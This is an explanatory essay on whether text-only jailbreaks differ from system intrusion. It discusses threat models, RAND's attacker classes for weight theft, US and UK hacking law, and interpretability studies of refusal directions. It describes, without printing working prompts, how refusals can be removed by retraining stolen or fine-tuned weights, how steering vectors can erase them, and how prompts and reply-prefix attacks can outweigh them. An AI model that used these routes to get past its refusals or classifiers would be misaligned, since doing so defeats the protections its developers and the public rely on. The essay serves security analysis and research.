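# Attacks on a language model's safety behaviour that need no system access: how they differ from system intrusion in threat models

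## What a deployed language model is and what a threat model says about it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The companies that make the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly keep them on their own machines and charge customers to use them over the internet. They also train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model, or the protections around it, to allow something they were meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks consist only of text. The attacker types a message, the service accepts it like any other user's, and the model gives help it should have refused.

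An attack on a model's safety behaviour that needs no system access seems unlike system intrusion, in which somebody crosses an authorisation boundary to reach, read or change accounts, servers, code, data or the model itself. Kumari writes in *Explained*, a newspaper guide for general readers from November 2026, that a successful jailbreak does not automatically mean that anyone has hacked the company or stolen its data. But both can give dangerous help to people who would misuse it, and it is not obvious whether they differ in kind or only in route. Settling that requires knowing what parts a deployed model has and how security engineers describe an attacker.

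### The parts of a deployed model

The core of a deployed language model is its weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how the program turns input text into output text. Training sets these numbers, and ordinary use does not change them. They are stored in files, and anyone with access to those files can in principle copy them. Anthropic guards its weights closely because anyone who obtained them could use the model without the protections of the deployed service.

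Customers rarely deal with the weights directly. A bank, for example, might offer its customers a chat assistant built on another company's model. The bank writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions in ordinary language that comes before the conversation. The conversation includes the customer's messages, the model's earlier replies, and any documents or web pages the application fetches. The system prompt and the conversation together make up the model's context, which is all the input the model processes before it produces its next words.

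*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bank's instructions, the customer's words and a stranger's web page have different authority but reach the model as a single sequence of text fragments, and nothing in current models enforces that ranking. A developer can train a model to give the system prompt priority, but this is weaker protection than an operating system provides when it stops one user from opening another user's files.

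The assistant may also have tools, which are connections to other software that let the model's output trigger actions such as searching a database, running a program or sending an e-mail. That software may act on the output before anyone has looked at it, whereas without tools the output is text on a screen and a person decides what to do with it.

All of this runs on ordinary computing infrastructure. A gateway checks who is calling, limits how often they may call, and bills them. Behind it, servers hold the weights and process many customers' requests together. Zhou and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the model's provider runs the gateway and servers while the application developer (the bank, in this case) assembles the context. An attacker's possible targets therefore belong to more than one firm.

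The remaining part consists of external safeguards, which operate outside the model and include account checks, limits on what tools may do, monitoring, and programs that screen the conversation. They work alongside the refusals trained into the model.

### How developers train refusal, and why they add classifiers

In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. At this stage the model has learned a lot about chemistry, programming and many other subjects, but it does not reliably refuse any kind of request. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, describes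 a typical sequence. People write ideal answers for the model to imitate. People also compare answers and mark the better ones, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the examples include dangerous requests and refusals score well, the model learns to refuse such requests.

This training gives the model a disposition to refuse certain requests. The weights contain no list of forbidden topics, and text in the model's context can strengthen or weaken the disposition. The training also may not remove the knowledge needed to answer the refused requests, so Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers may try to recover capabilities that fine-tuning had curbed.

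OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some idea of how well such training now works. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but OpenAI chose the tests, and Astra still did not refuse roughly one request in twelve.

This is why there is a second layer, the classifier. It is a separate and usually smaller AI system that monitors the conversation as it happens and checks whether a request or reply belongs to a forbidden class. If it does, the service can block the exchange. Anthropic justifies this as "defense in depth", since no single protection is perfect but defeating several at once is much harder. According to Kumari, Anthropic reported that its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in tests with 10,000 prompts.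 Kumari gives no date for the test, so the figures are more useful as an illustration than as a description of any current product.

Some classifiers are slightly less clearly separate from the model. OpenAI has added "activation classifiers", which read the model's internal signals while it generates an answer instead of reading the finished text. They are still external safeguards in the sense used here, because OpenAI could remove one without changing the model's weights.

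Developers also like classifiers because they can change them quickly. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that when the model came back on 1 July, Anthropic had put a new classifier in front of the unchanged core model. The company claims that this classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of test cases. The service passes blocked requests to an older model. Adding the classifier changed the service's safety behaviour, meaning what the deployed system as a whole does with dangerous requests.

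The same separation lets a company sell one model under two sets of rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* describes Mythos 5 as a less restricted version of the base model that underlies Fable 5. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to a select group of US organisations.

Anthropic sets its classifiers' boundary with a safety margin, so they block some harmless requests along with the harmful ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its other models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the service switched him to a weaker model, though Fable 5 later answered the question normally. A developer could stop nearly all jailbreaks by blocking nearly everything, but then it would have no product, so some gap between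 what is forbidden and what is blocked is likely to remain.

### What a threat model states

Security engineers try not to ask whether a system is secure and leave it at that. They ask whether it is secure against a particular kind of opponent, and they write the opponent down in a threat model. It has four parts:

- the attacker: who might attack, with what skill, money and patience;
- the access: what the attacker can reach, send, read or change;
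- the goal: what the attacker wants;
- the asset: what the defender has to protect.

A claim that a language model is safe is hard to assess unless it states which parties are trusted. Zhou and colleagues found that research on language models differs on this point. Researchers who study jailbreaks assume a malicious user and an honest provider. Those who study prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read, mostly assume a malicious third party and an innocent user. Those who study encrypted computation assume that the provider is curious about its customers' data. A defence that works well under one of these assumptions may do nothing under another.

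Access needs finer distinctions than the other parts of a threat model. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four attacker capabilities: sending queries to the service, controlling documents or other resources the model will read, controlling some of its training data, and controlling the model itself, for example by altering its parameters. They treat the attacker's knowledge as a separate dimension, ranging from full knowledge of the weights to almost none. The four-part scheme can include knowledge under access, because what an attacker knows about a model depends largely on which parts they can inspect.

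The traditional vocabulary for describing harm to the asset comes from computer security, which sorts what can go wrong by three properties. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can read it. Someone who copies the weights or reads another customer's conversation breaches it. Integrity means that data and systems stay as their owners intend and work as intended. An attacker who slips corrupted examples into the training data breaches it. Availability means that legitimate users can use the service when they need it. An attacker who swamps the servers with requests that take very long to process breaches it.

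### The thief and the talker

Suppose two attackers want the same language model to write a working program that exploits a flaw in a hospital network's software. The service refuses anyone who asks for this outright. One attacker, the thief, breaks into the provider's servers, copies the model's weights and retrains the copy until it stops refusing. The other, the talker, opens an ordinary customer account and tries one approach after another in conversation with the model until it complies or the talker gives up.

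*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a study of how weights might be stolen from a data centre, assumes that the attacker is an "advanced persistent threat", a skilled group that breaks into a network and stays there unnoticed. The group has already compromised the server and reached the unencrypted weights. It has no insider to carry them out on a storage device, so it has to send them over the network slowly enough to escape notice. The size of the files makes this harder. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, including a limit on the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold its weights.

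Retraining a stolen model to remove its safety training is easier than stealing it. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that modest additional fine-tuning is enough to remove the safety training from open-weight models, which anyone may download. A thief with stolen weights is in much the same position as someone who has downloaded open ones, except that a frontier model is more expensive to use because it needs hardware and engineers that few organisations have. The provider's classifiers, account checks and monitoring don't constrain the thief, because they run on the provider's servers.

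An attacker who only sends prompts has no such access. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) assumes an attacker who can write any prompt, read the reply and try again, but who cannot see the weights, the system prompt or the training data. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) likewise allows only public, documented interfaces and rules out source code and internal infrastructure. Any customer has this level of access. An attacker limited to it faces every protection the provider has in place, and may lose the account for trying.

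| Part of the threat model | The thief | The talker |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A skilled group with time, money and its own hardware | Anyone with an account and some skill at writing prompts |
| Access | The provider's servers and the weights on them | The offered interface: text in, text out |
| Goal | A working exploit that the service refuses to write | A working exploit that the service refuses to write |
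| Asset | The weights, and the limits on what the model will do | The safety behaviour of the service |

The two kinds of attack have the same goals, and the same attackers could carry out both. A group might first try prompting the model, then turn to theft if that fails. Even then, the two cases differ in the access the attackers have. That access determines which asset the threat model lists, since attackers can only damage what they can reach.

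The three security properties easily cover the thief, who breaches confidentiality by copying the weights. They fit the talker less well, because the talker takes no secret file, alters nothing on the provider's servers and leaves the service running for everyone else. Instead, the talker gets the model to violate its provider's policy. Zhou and colleagues count this as a failure of integrity, which they call "behavioral integrity". Vassilev and colleagues, who use "privacy" for the property traditionally called confidentiality, put it in a separate fourth category, "misuse enablement", which means getting around the technical restrictions that an owner has placed on a system's use.

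Developers plan for both attackers. The stated aims of the safety standard in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) are to make the company's models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to keep unauthorised people from getting the weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports training GPT-6 Astra to resist jailbreaks and encrypting copies of the model saved during development. But a company can run two defence programmes simply for convenience, so their existence leaves three questions open. Can an attacker get with text alone what a thief gets by breaking in? If so, is the text attack a different kind of attack, or the same kind by an easier route? And which attacker should the people hired to test a model before release assume they face?

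## What counts as access, and what counts as intrusion

Someone who breaks into a system and someone who attacks a model by talking to it have different access, but "access" can mean three things that a threat model has to distinguish. It can mean the interface a person can reach, such as a chat window or a server. It can also mean what they know about how the system works inside, or what the owner permits them to do.

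People use the word "access" for a way into a system, knowledge of its design, and permission to use it, because the three usually go together. An engineer who helped build a model can log in to the servers, knows the model's design and has permission to work on it. But the three don't always go together. Suppose a bank builds its chat assistant on a model that anyone may download. A customer who has downloaded the model can inspect every number in it, but she can reach the bank's assistant only through a chat window and has only a customer's permission. A former employee of the developer may remember the design in detail but have no login and no right to one. Someone who guesses a stranger's password gets the stranger's interface without special knowledge or permission.

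A person intrudes if they access a system without permission. The interface an attacker can use and their knowledge of the system mostly determine what they can do.

### Six levels of access

The chat window is the lowest level of access. A user can type messages, attach files and read the replies. She normally can't see the system prompt, and she can influence the model only through what it reads in that conversation.

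A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send requests to the model without changing its weights. The customer writes the system prompt as well as the messages, and can often set how random the model's word choices are. She can also send thousands of requests overnight, so a technique that works once in a thousand attempts becomes usable.

Some APIs also return output probabilities. Before a model writes each word fragment, it computes a probability for every fragment that could come next, and the API returns the highest of these with the text. Developers use them to judge how confident a model was, and attackers can use them to detect partial progress. If rewording a request lowers the chance of a refusal from 99% to 70%, an attacker at a chat window will probably see two refusals and learn nothing from them, but the probabilities may show that the second wording came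 closer to working.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads example conversations, and the provider trains a copy of the model further on them and hosts the result. The customer can therefore change the weights without seeing them. This means the levels of access don't form a single order, because output probabilities let a customer observe more, fine-tuning lets her change more, and a provider can offer either without the other.

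Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model, read its internal signals and calculate how a small change in the input would alter the output, but they change only their own copy. An intruder who controls the developer's infrastructure can affect other users too. They could read customers' conversations, switch off a classifier or replace the model that the public uses. They wouldn't automatically get a copy of the weights, which the developer may guard separately.

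| Level | What a person can observe | What a person can change | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Replies | Messages and attached files | Black-box |
| Programming interface | Replies, in large numbers | The system prompt and settings as well | Black-box |
| Output probabilities | How likely the model was to write something else | Nothing further | Black-box or grey-box |
| Fine-tuning service | Replies from the retrained copy | The weights of that copy, unseen | None that fits well |
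| Weights | Everything inside the model | Everything in one's own copy | White-box |
| Developer's infrastructure | Possibly other customers' data, code and logs | Possibly the service that everyone uses | None that fits well |

The labels in the last column are older than chatbots, and researchers use them loosely. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) defines them by how much the attacker knows about the system, which is everything for a white-box attacker, something for a grey-box attacker and nothing for a black-box attacker. But it also describes the black-box attacker as a legitimate user of the public API, so its description covers interface and permission as well as knowledge. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) defines the white-box attacker by full access to the model's internal details and the grey-box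 attacker by partial knowledge of them.

Everyone agrees that access through a chat window is black-box and that possession of the weights is white-box. The labels work less well for cases in between, such as a fine-tuning customer who can alter a model without knowing anything about its architecture. They also don't show whether the attacker had permission. A student who downloads an openly published model and a spy who steals a closed one are both white-box attackers, but only the spy has broken into a system.

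### Crossing an authorisation boundary

NIST's glossary of security terms defines intrusion in two ways, and jailbreaks may fit only the second. Under the first, an intruder gains or tries to gain access to a system or its resources without authorisation. Under the second, an intrusion is any set of actions that attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a resource. Someone who jailbreaks a model through their own account has authorised access, so the first definition doesn't cover them. The second might, if getting a model to break its provider's policy is a failure of integrity, as Zhou and colleagues hold.

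Defining intrusion by authorisation is more useful here than defining it by damage. A definition by damage groups a thief with someone who only talks to the model, without considering whether they used different routes. A provider can have good reason to respond to a jailbreak without calling it an intrusion. NIST's wider term, "incident", also covers violations of acceptable use policies, so it can include jailbreaks.

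An authorisation boundary exists wherever someone entitled to control a resource has decided who may reach, read or change it. Intrusion means crossing that boundary without permission, by any method. A caller who talks an employee into revealing a password and then uses it is intruding, just like someone who exploits a software flaw, so the use of words can't be what distinguishes jailbreaks from intrusion.

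### RAND's account of how someone would steal a model

RAND, a US research organisation, has studied in detail how intrusion against an AI developer might work. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) examines how someone could steal a frontier model's weights and what it would take to stop them. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They then sorted attackers into five classes by the "operational capacity" (OC) behind a single operation.

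| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
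| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each class can do everything the class below it can. OC3 is an odd mixture of criminal syndicates and insiders, who have far less money than a syndicate but start with access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because a strong defence against either costs about the same.

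The study lists 38 ways of getting closer to the weights, which RAND calls attack vectors, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated or using leaked passwords. Others have little to do with computers, such as bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, compromised suppliers, armed break-in and military takeover. For each class, the experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 on how likely one operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The scores are rough summaries of opinion. The experts largely agreed about conventional hacking but differed widely about physical and human methods, and most agreed that there was large uncertainty about attacks specific to AI.

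RAND's scheme doesn't include someone who attacks a model's safety behaviour only by talking to it. RAND set aside the misuse of legitimate APIs as a separate problem, and it left out prompt injection unless it leads to code execution, because otherwise it is unlikely to help anyone steal weights. RAND chose this scope to protect one asset, the weights, so the exclusions aren't expert support for treating jailbreaks as a different kind of attack. RAND did include "model extraction", in which an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to train an imitation. It lists this as theft, but model extraction isn't an intrusion in the sense used here, because a paying customer can attempt it without crossing any authorisation boundary.

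RAND has since extended the study without replacing it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which can leak through a conversation as easily as through a server. It keeps the five attacker classes and lists 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to this kind of secret. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is a practical guide to AI system security more generally, written for developers and policy staff.

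A footnote in the newer study creates a problem for the definition of intrusion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that an insider acts "without authorization" when she passes a secret to someone who should not have it, even if her own login is valid. On this view, permission applies to particular acts as well as to people. That seems right, since a bank clerk who may open the vault still may not take the money home. The talker's provider likewise lets him send prompts but not jailbreaks, so every jailbreak would seem to be an unauthorised act, and therefore an intrusion.

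Whether an act counts as intrusion must depend on what it reaches. An insider who leaks a secret gives protected information to someone who isn't authorised to have it. A user who talks a model out of its safety behaviour gets a newly written reply to his own message, through the channel the provider built for replies. He has broken a rule about how to use the service, but he hasn't reached an account, server, code, data or weights that the provider closed to him, unless the reply contains something like another customer's records.

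### Four borderline cases

Suppose a customer pays for a fine-tuning service and uploads examples chosen to train away the model's refusals, as the thief does with a stolen model. She has probably broken the provider's terms, but she has not intruded, because the provider sold her permission to alter the weights of her copy, she never gets to read them, and nobody else's copy changes. This is not a contextual attack either, because a contextual attack changes a model's behaviour only through its input while running, and training changes the weights. A threat model that lists only break-ins and jailbreaks will therefore omit this attack. If the provider offered fine-tuning only to vetted firms and she posed as one, she would also have crossed an access boundary.

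Someone who buys a stolen password, logs in to a stranger's account and asks the model for a soup recipe has committed an intrusion, even though the request is harmless and the model behaves as it should. This falls under the compromise of existing credentials, one of RAND's nine categories. A stolen account doesn't normally help an attacker get around refusals, because the model would refuse the account's owner too. But an attacker with a stolen login from an organisation allowed to use Mythos 5 might get, without a jailbreak, an answer that the public Fable 5 would refuse to give.

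A model with openly published weights has no boundary to cross. The developer has given everyone permission to copy it, so someone who retrains it until it stops refusing has not intruded, even if a licence forbids the result. RAND excludes such models from its study, since securing a particular copy is pointless once the model is public. Leaked weights are harder to classify. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Whoever released the files without permission crossed a boundary. Someone who downloads them from a public website a year later benefits from that intrusion, but it seems best to say that she has not committed one herself, even though the owner never agreed to give her the files.

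In most jailbreaks, people use their own accounts in ways the terms of service forbid. Companies sometimes call this hacking. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024 draft) reports that OpenAI did so when it asked a New York court to dismiss a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, claiming the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. If the newspaper used accounts it was entitled to use, "hacked" was the wrong word by the definition given here.

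A provider could write its terms so that a user loses permission to log in as soon as he attempts a jailbreak. Every jailbreak would then count as an intrusion, even though the attacker's actions were the same. To avoid this, the definition has to treat rules about who may access the system as boundaries, and rules about what users may do with that access as conditions of use. A ban is a rule about who may access the system, so a banned user who returns under a false name does intrude. The distinction is imperfect, and American courts disagreed about it for more than a decade.

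### Whether a jailbreak breaks American hacking law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from the mid-1980s. Its central provision punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information. Courts apply it to practically any computer connected to the internet. According to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), by EFF, a digital-rights group that has campaigned for years to narrow the law, the act does not explain what either phrase means.

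Most of the disagreement was about users whom the owner had let in. Some courts held that these users exceeded authorised access only if they got round a technical barrier, while others thought a breach of the terms of service could be enough. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) pointed out that the broader reading could help prosecutors where the statute's wording was a poor fit for an attack on a machine-learning system. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) favoured the narrower reading, arguing that the broader one turns breaches of private contracts into crimes and that owners who suffer losses already have other remedies.

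In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took up what Ohm's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* calls a "decade-plus-old circuit split". Van Buren, a police officer, had used his valid login to a police database to look up information for money, in an FBI sting. The Court ruled in his favour, describing its test as whether the gates are up or down. A user violates the provision by entering a part of a computer that is closed to them, but not by entering an open part for a bad purpose. Under RAND's 2026 footnote, Van Buren would have acted without authorisation because he was passing protected information to an outsider. Under the CFAA he did not, because its boundary surrounds the login, while RAND's surrounds the information.

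Albert and colleagues ask how the test applies to prompts that get a model to disregard its safety instructions, which they call direct prompt injections, a term that includes jailbreaks. They think an attacker who had no permission to use the model would almost certainly be liable. Good intentions would be no defence, because the courts ask only whether the person meant to gain access. They consider the question open for a user with an account, because *Van Buren* allows liability for obtaining information from "areas" of a computer that are closed to the user, and nobody knows what counts as an area of a language model.

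The case against liability relies on passages where the Court describes exceeding access as entering a place. On that reading, a user who types into the prompt box stays where she is allowed to be. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into telling him something confidential, which may be wrong but is not entry. The case for liability relies on other passages, which describe the offence as obtaining information located in areas that are "off limits" and don't mention entering them. On that wording, someone who gets round a safety filter may have obtained what the filter put off limits. The Court also declined to decide whether a gate must be technical or can be a contract term. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

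That seems a little generous to the prosecution in jailbreak cases. The argument is strongest when a prompt extracts something that already exists and that the provider keeps secret, such as the system prompt or private training data. The Court's examples of areas were files, folders and databases. When a model composes instructions for an exploit, no file contained those instructions beforehand, so it is hard to say which area they were in. A prosecutor could reply that the information was in the weights, and that the prompt box and the model behind it are different areas. But the provider invites every user to draw on the weights with every message. Albert and colleagues also suggest that courts might regard a language model as one large database with no internal areas, and that this would widen liability. The opposite seems more likely, since a user with permission to query an undivided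 database is authorised to access all of it.

Another provision of the act doesn't depend on areas at all. It forbids anyone knowingly to send a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a computer, and the statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A prompt probably counts as something sent. Whether a jailbreak causes damage is more doubtful. Courts have generally refused to count mere disclosure of information. They did find damage when a union's e-mail campaign stopped a company from using its own mail and telephones. Albert and colleagues therefore expect liability mainly where an attack disrupts the service or has lasting effects on other users. The ordinary jailbreak affects one conversation and leaves everyone else's alone. (For instructions planted in a web page or document, they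 think liability less likely still under the access provisions, because an innocent user does the accessing.)

Stretching the act this far also raises a constitutional objection, since most jailbreaks are in plain English and the First Amendment protects speech. In 2008 the Massachusetts transit authority argued that some students would break the act's damage provision by giving a conference talk on how to ride the subway free. The judge suggested at a hearing that "information", in a list with "program", "code" and "command", had a narrower and more technical meaning. The parties then settled, so there is no ruling to rely on. A court could answer the objection by saying that a prompt, unlike a talk, makes a machine do something.

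In *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime*, Sacharoff would narrow the act through the state of mind it requires of a defendant. He thinks courts and scholars have been wrong to focus on the meaning of "without authorization". His approach might protect a tester who honestly believed the provider allowed her work, but it would settle only whether to punish the person who carried out a jailbreak, not whether the jailbreak is an intrusion.

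### British law, and protection for researchers

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on authorisation, but its wording leaves more room for an argument about purpose. A person commits an offence if they make a computer perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control access "of the kind in question" nor consent from someone who does. A defendant would argue that the provider consented to this kind of access by agreeing to let users exchange messages with its model, while a prosecutor would argue that this consent doesn't cover jailbreaks.

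The High Court accepted a similar argument in *DPP v Lennon* (2006). Lennon had flooded a former employer with e-mails, and the court held that a company which accepts e-mail does not consent to e-mails sent to disrupt its system. His offence fell under an earlier version of section 3 of the act, and a flood of e-mail is much more clearly harmful than a model answering a question it should have refused. But section 3 now covers unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a program, and a prosecutor could argue that a program built to refuse is not operating properly when it complies. The claim that a jailbreak is an unauthorised act therefore looks somewhat stronger under British law than under American law.

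This uncertainty also affects honest testers, because they send the same prompts as attackers. In May 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. Albert and colleagues point out that the department could change this policy at any time. The policy also doesn't bind companies, and *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022), a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, warns that researchers may still face civil liability. In March 2024 twenty-three AI experts called for a safe harbour, a promise to protect people who test AI systems in good faith, and more than 350 others signed a letter in support. Albert and colleagues back both voluntary promises from companies and changes to the statute. The promises are quicker to get, but they let the company being tested decide who is acting in good faith.

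Supporters of independent AI testing also sought protection under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The supporters asked for an exemption for research into bias and other harmful output from generative models, arguing that fear of liability was holding such research back. In October 2024 the Office advised against it, and the Librarian granted none. The Office thought the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans and restrictive terms, came from the platforms' control over their own services rather than from section 1201. The refusal was a limited setback. If testing a model with prompts does not circumvent an access control, nobody needs an exemption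 to do it, and an exemption would not have stopped a provider from closing a tester's account or suing her for breach of contract.

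## How text alone can change a model's safety behaviour

A customer who jailbreaks a model through her own account doesn't change its weights, and the next customer who makes the same request in plain words will probably be refused. Still, for one conversation, the model gave help that its training should have prevented. Since the model itself didn't change, this behaviour needs an explanation other than damage, which is what people suggest when they say, as they often do, that the attacker "weakened" the model's safety behaviour.

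### Refusal as a function of context

A language model has no store of fixed replies. Given its weights and a context, it assigns a probability to every reply it could write, and the service draws one reply from that distribution. The usual notation is p(reply | weights, context), where the bar means "given". Some of the possible replies are refusals, so the chance of a refusal is the sum of their probabilities:

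P(refusal | weights, context) = the sum of p(reply | weights, context) over all replies that refuse

An attacker with ordinary access writes much of the model's context. Without any change to its weights, the model can have a 99% chance of refusing a request in one context and a 5% chance of refusing the same request in another.

Developers want refusal to depend on context. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller should get one answer in a hospital's system for pharmacists and another in a homework app for children. A model should also be able to explain how to kill the lights in a bedroom. A fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden words, would handle these cases badly. But attackers can exploit a model's sensitivity to context, because the model can infer who is asking only from the text.

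Each word fragment the model writes also joins the context for the next, so it doesn't settle the matter of refusal once and for all at the start. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced how Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular replies. The opening words of a refusal pushed the rest of the sentence towards refusing, just as the opening words of a compliant answer had pushed the model to go on complying in an earlier case. (They ask readers to treat the note as preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.)

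### Damaged, not triggered, or outweighed

A smoke alarm can fail to empty a building because someone has removed the battery, because the smoke never reaches the sensor, or because the alarm rings but someone announces over the loudspeaker that it's only a drill. In all three cases, someone watching from the street sees that nobody comes out.

Refusal can fail in three ways. Someone can damage the mechanism by altering the weights that produce refusal, for example by retraining a stolen copy of the model. The mechanism can also fail to trigger because nothing in the model's processing marks the request as harmful. Or the processing can mark the request as harmful, but something else in the context has more influence on the reply.

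An attacker who only sends text can't cause damage in this sense, so a jailbreak must work by leaving the mechanism untriggered or by outweighing it. A tester can't tell which happened by counting refusals. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that these two cases call for opposite remedies. If an attack degrades the model's internal representation of harm, the developer needs more or better safety data. If the representation survives but the model fails to act on it, the developer needs to repair the link between the representation and the model's behaviour. Telling the cases apart requires looking inside the model, which outside researchers can do only if they can download its weights.

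### What refusal looks like inside a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word fragment. A list of several thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the step from one point to another has a direction. Much research on the insides of models consists of looking for directions that correspond to something recognisable.

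Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one for refusal. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, which are the individual numbers in the weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and took a difference:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

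This gives a candidate direction for every layer at several positions in the text, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best. When they erased that direction from the activations, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B, a small Google model, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Editing the weights to remove the direction permanently had the same effect as erasing it from the activations, and the edited models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

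Those edits require access to the weights, so they are examples of damage and don't show that text can have the same effect. They do show that refusal in these models depends on something small and easy to isolate. Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do. The directions were related but distinct, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding any of them made the model refuse more of everything, harmful or not. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in several other categories. *Minionese* (2026),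 a study of model safety across languages, also describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues in which families of directions could control refusal. A single direction therefore seems to control refusal well, but it doesn't seem to be the whole mechanism.

Arditi and colleagues said they didn't know what their direction represented. It might stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. This matters for the three readings because if harm and refusal were the same thing inside the model, a model that stopped refusing would also have stopped detecting harm, so there would be no harm signal for other considerations to outweigh.

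*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations in the open models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the end of the user's message and at the end of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the end of the message, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to accept resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the formatting tokens, they resembled those for harmless requests that it accepted. This suggests that the first position holds information about harm and the second holds information about refusal.

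To test whether the harm direction and the refusal direction were distinct, researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't, so judging a request harmful called for the agreeable word. Adding the harm direction to harmless requests flipped the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that each direction has its own effect on what the model writes.

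Other studies also find signs of harm in the activations of models that don't refuse. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests that reach a model through a tool. The model's activations could still be used to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with scores from 0.73 to 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examined an attack on the start of the model's reply rather than on the request. In four models from three families, a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) scored 0.91 to 0.98 for harm on the requests that got through, as high as on those the models refused. The attack comes after the request, so it could not have erased that signal. The researchers then restored the harm signal in the reply. Restoring it over the first half brought back as much refusal as restoring it throughout,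 while restoring it over the second half had almost no effect. The model seems to settle on refusing or complying early in its reply, and can do so without using what it has already computed about the request.

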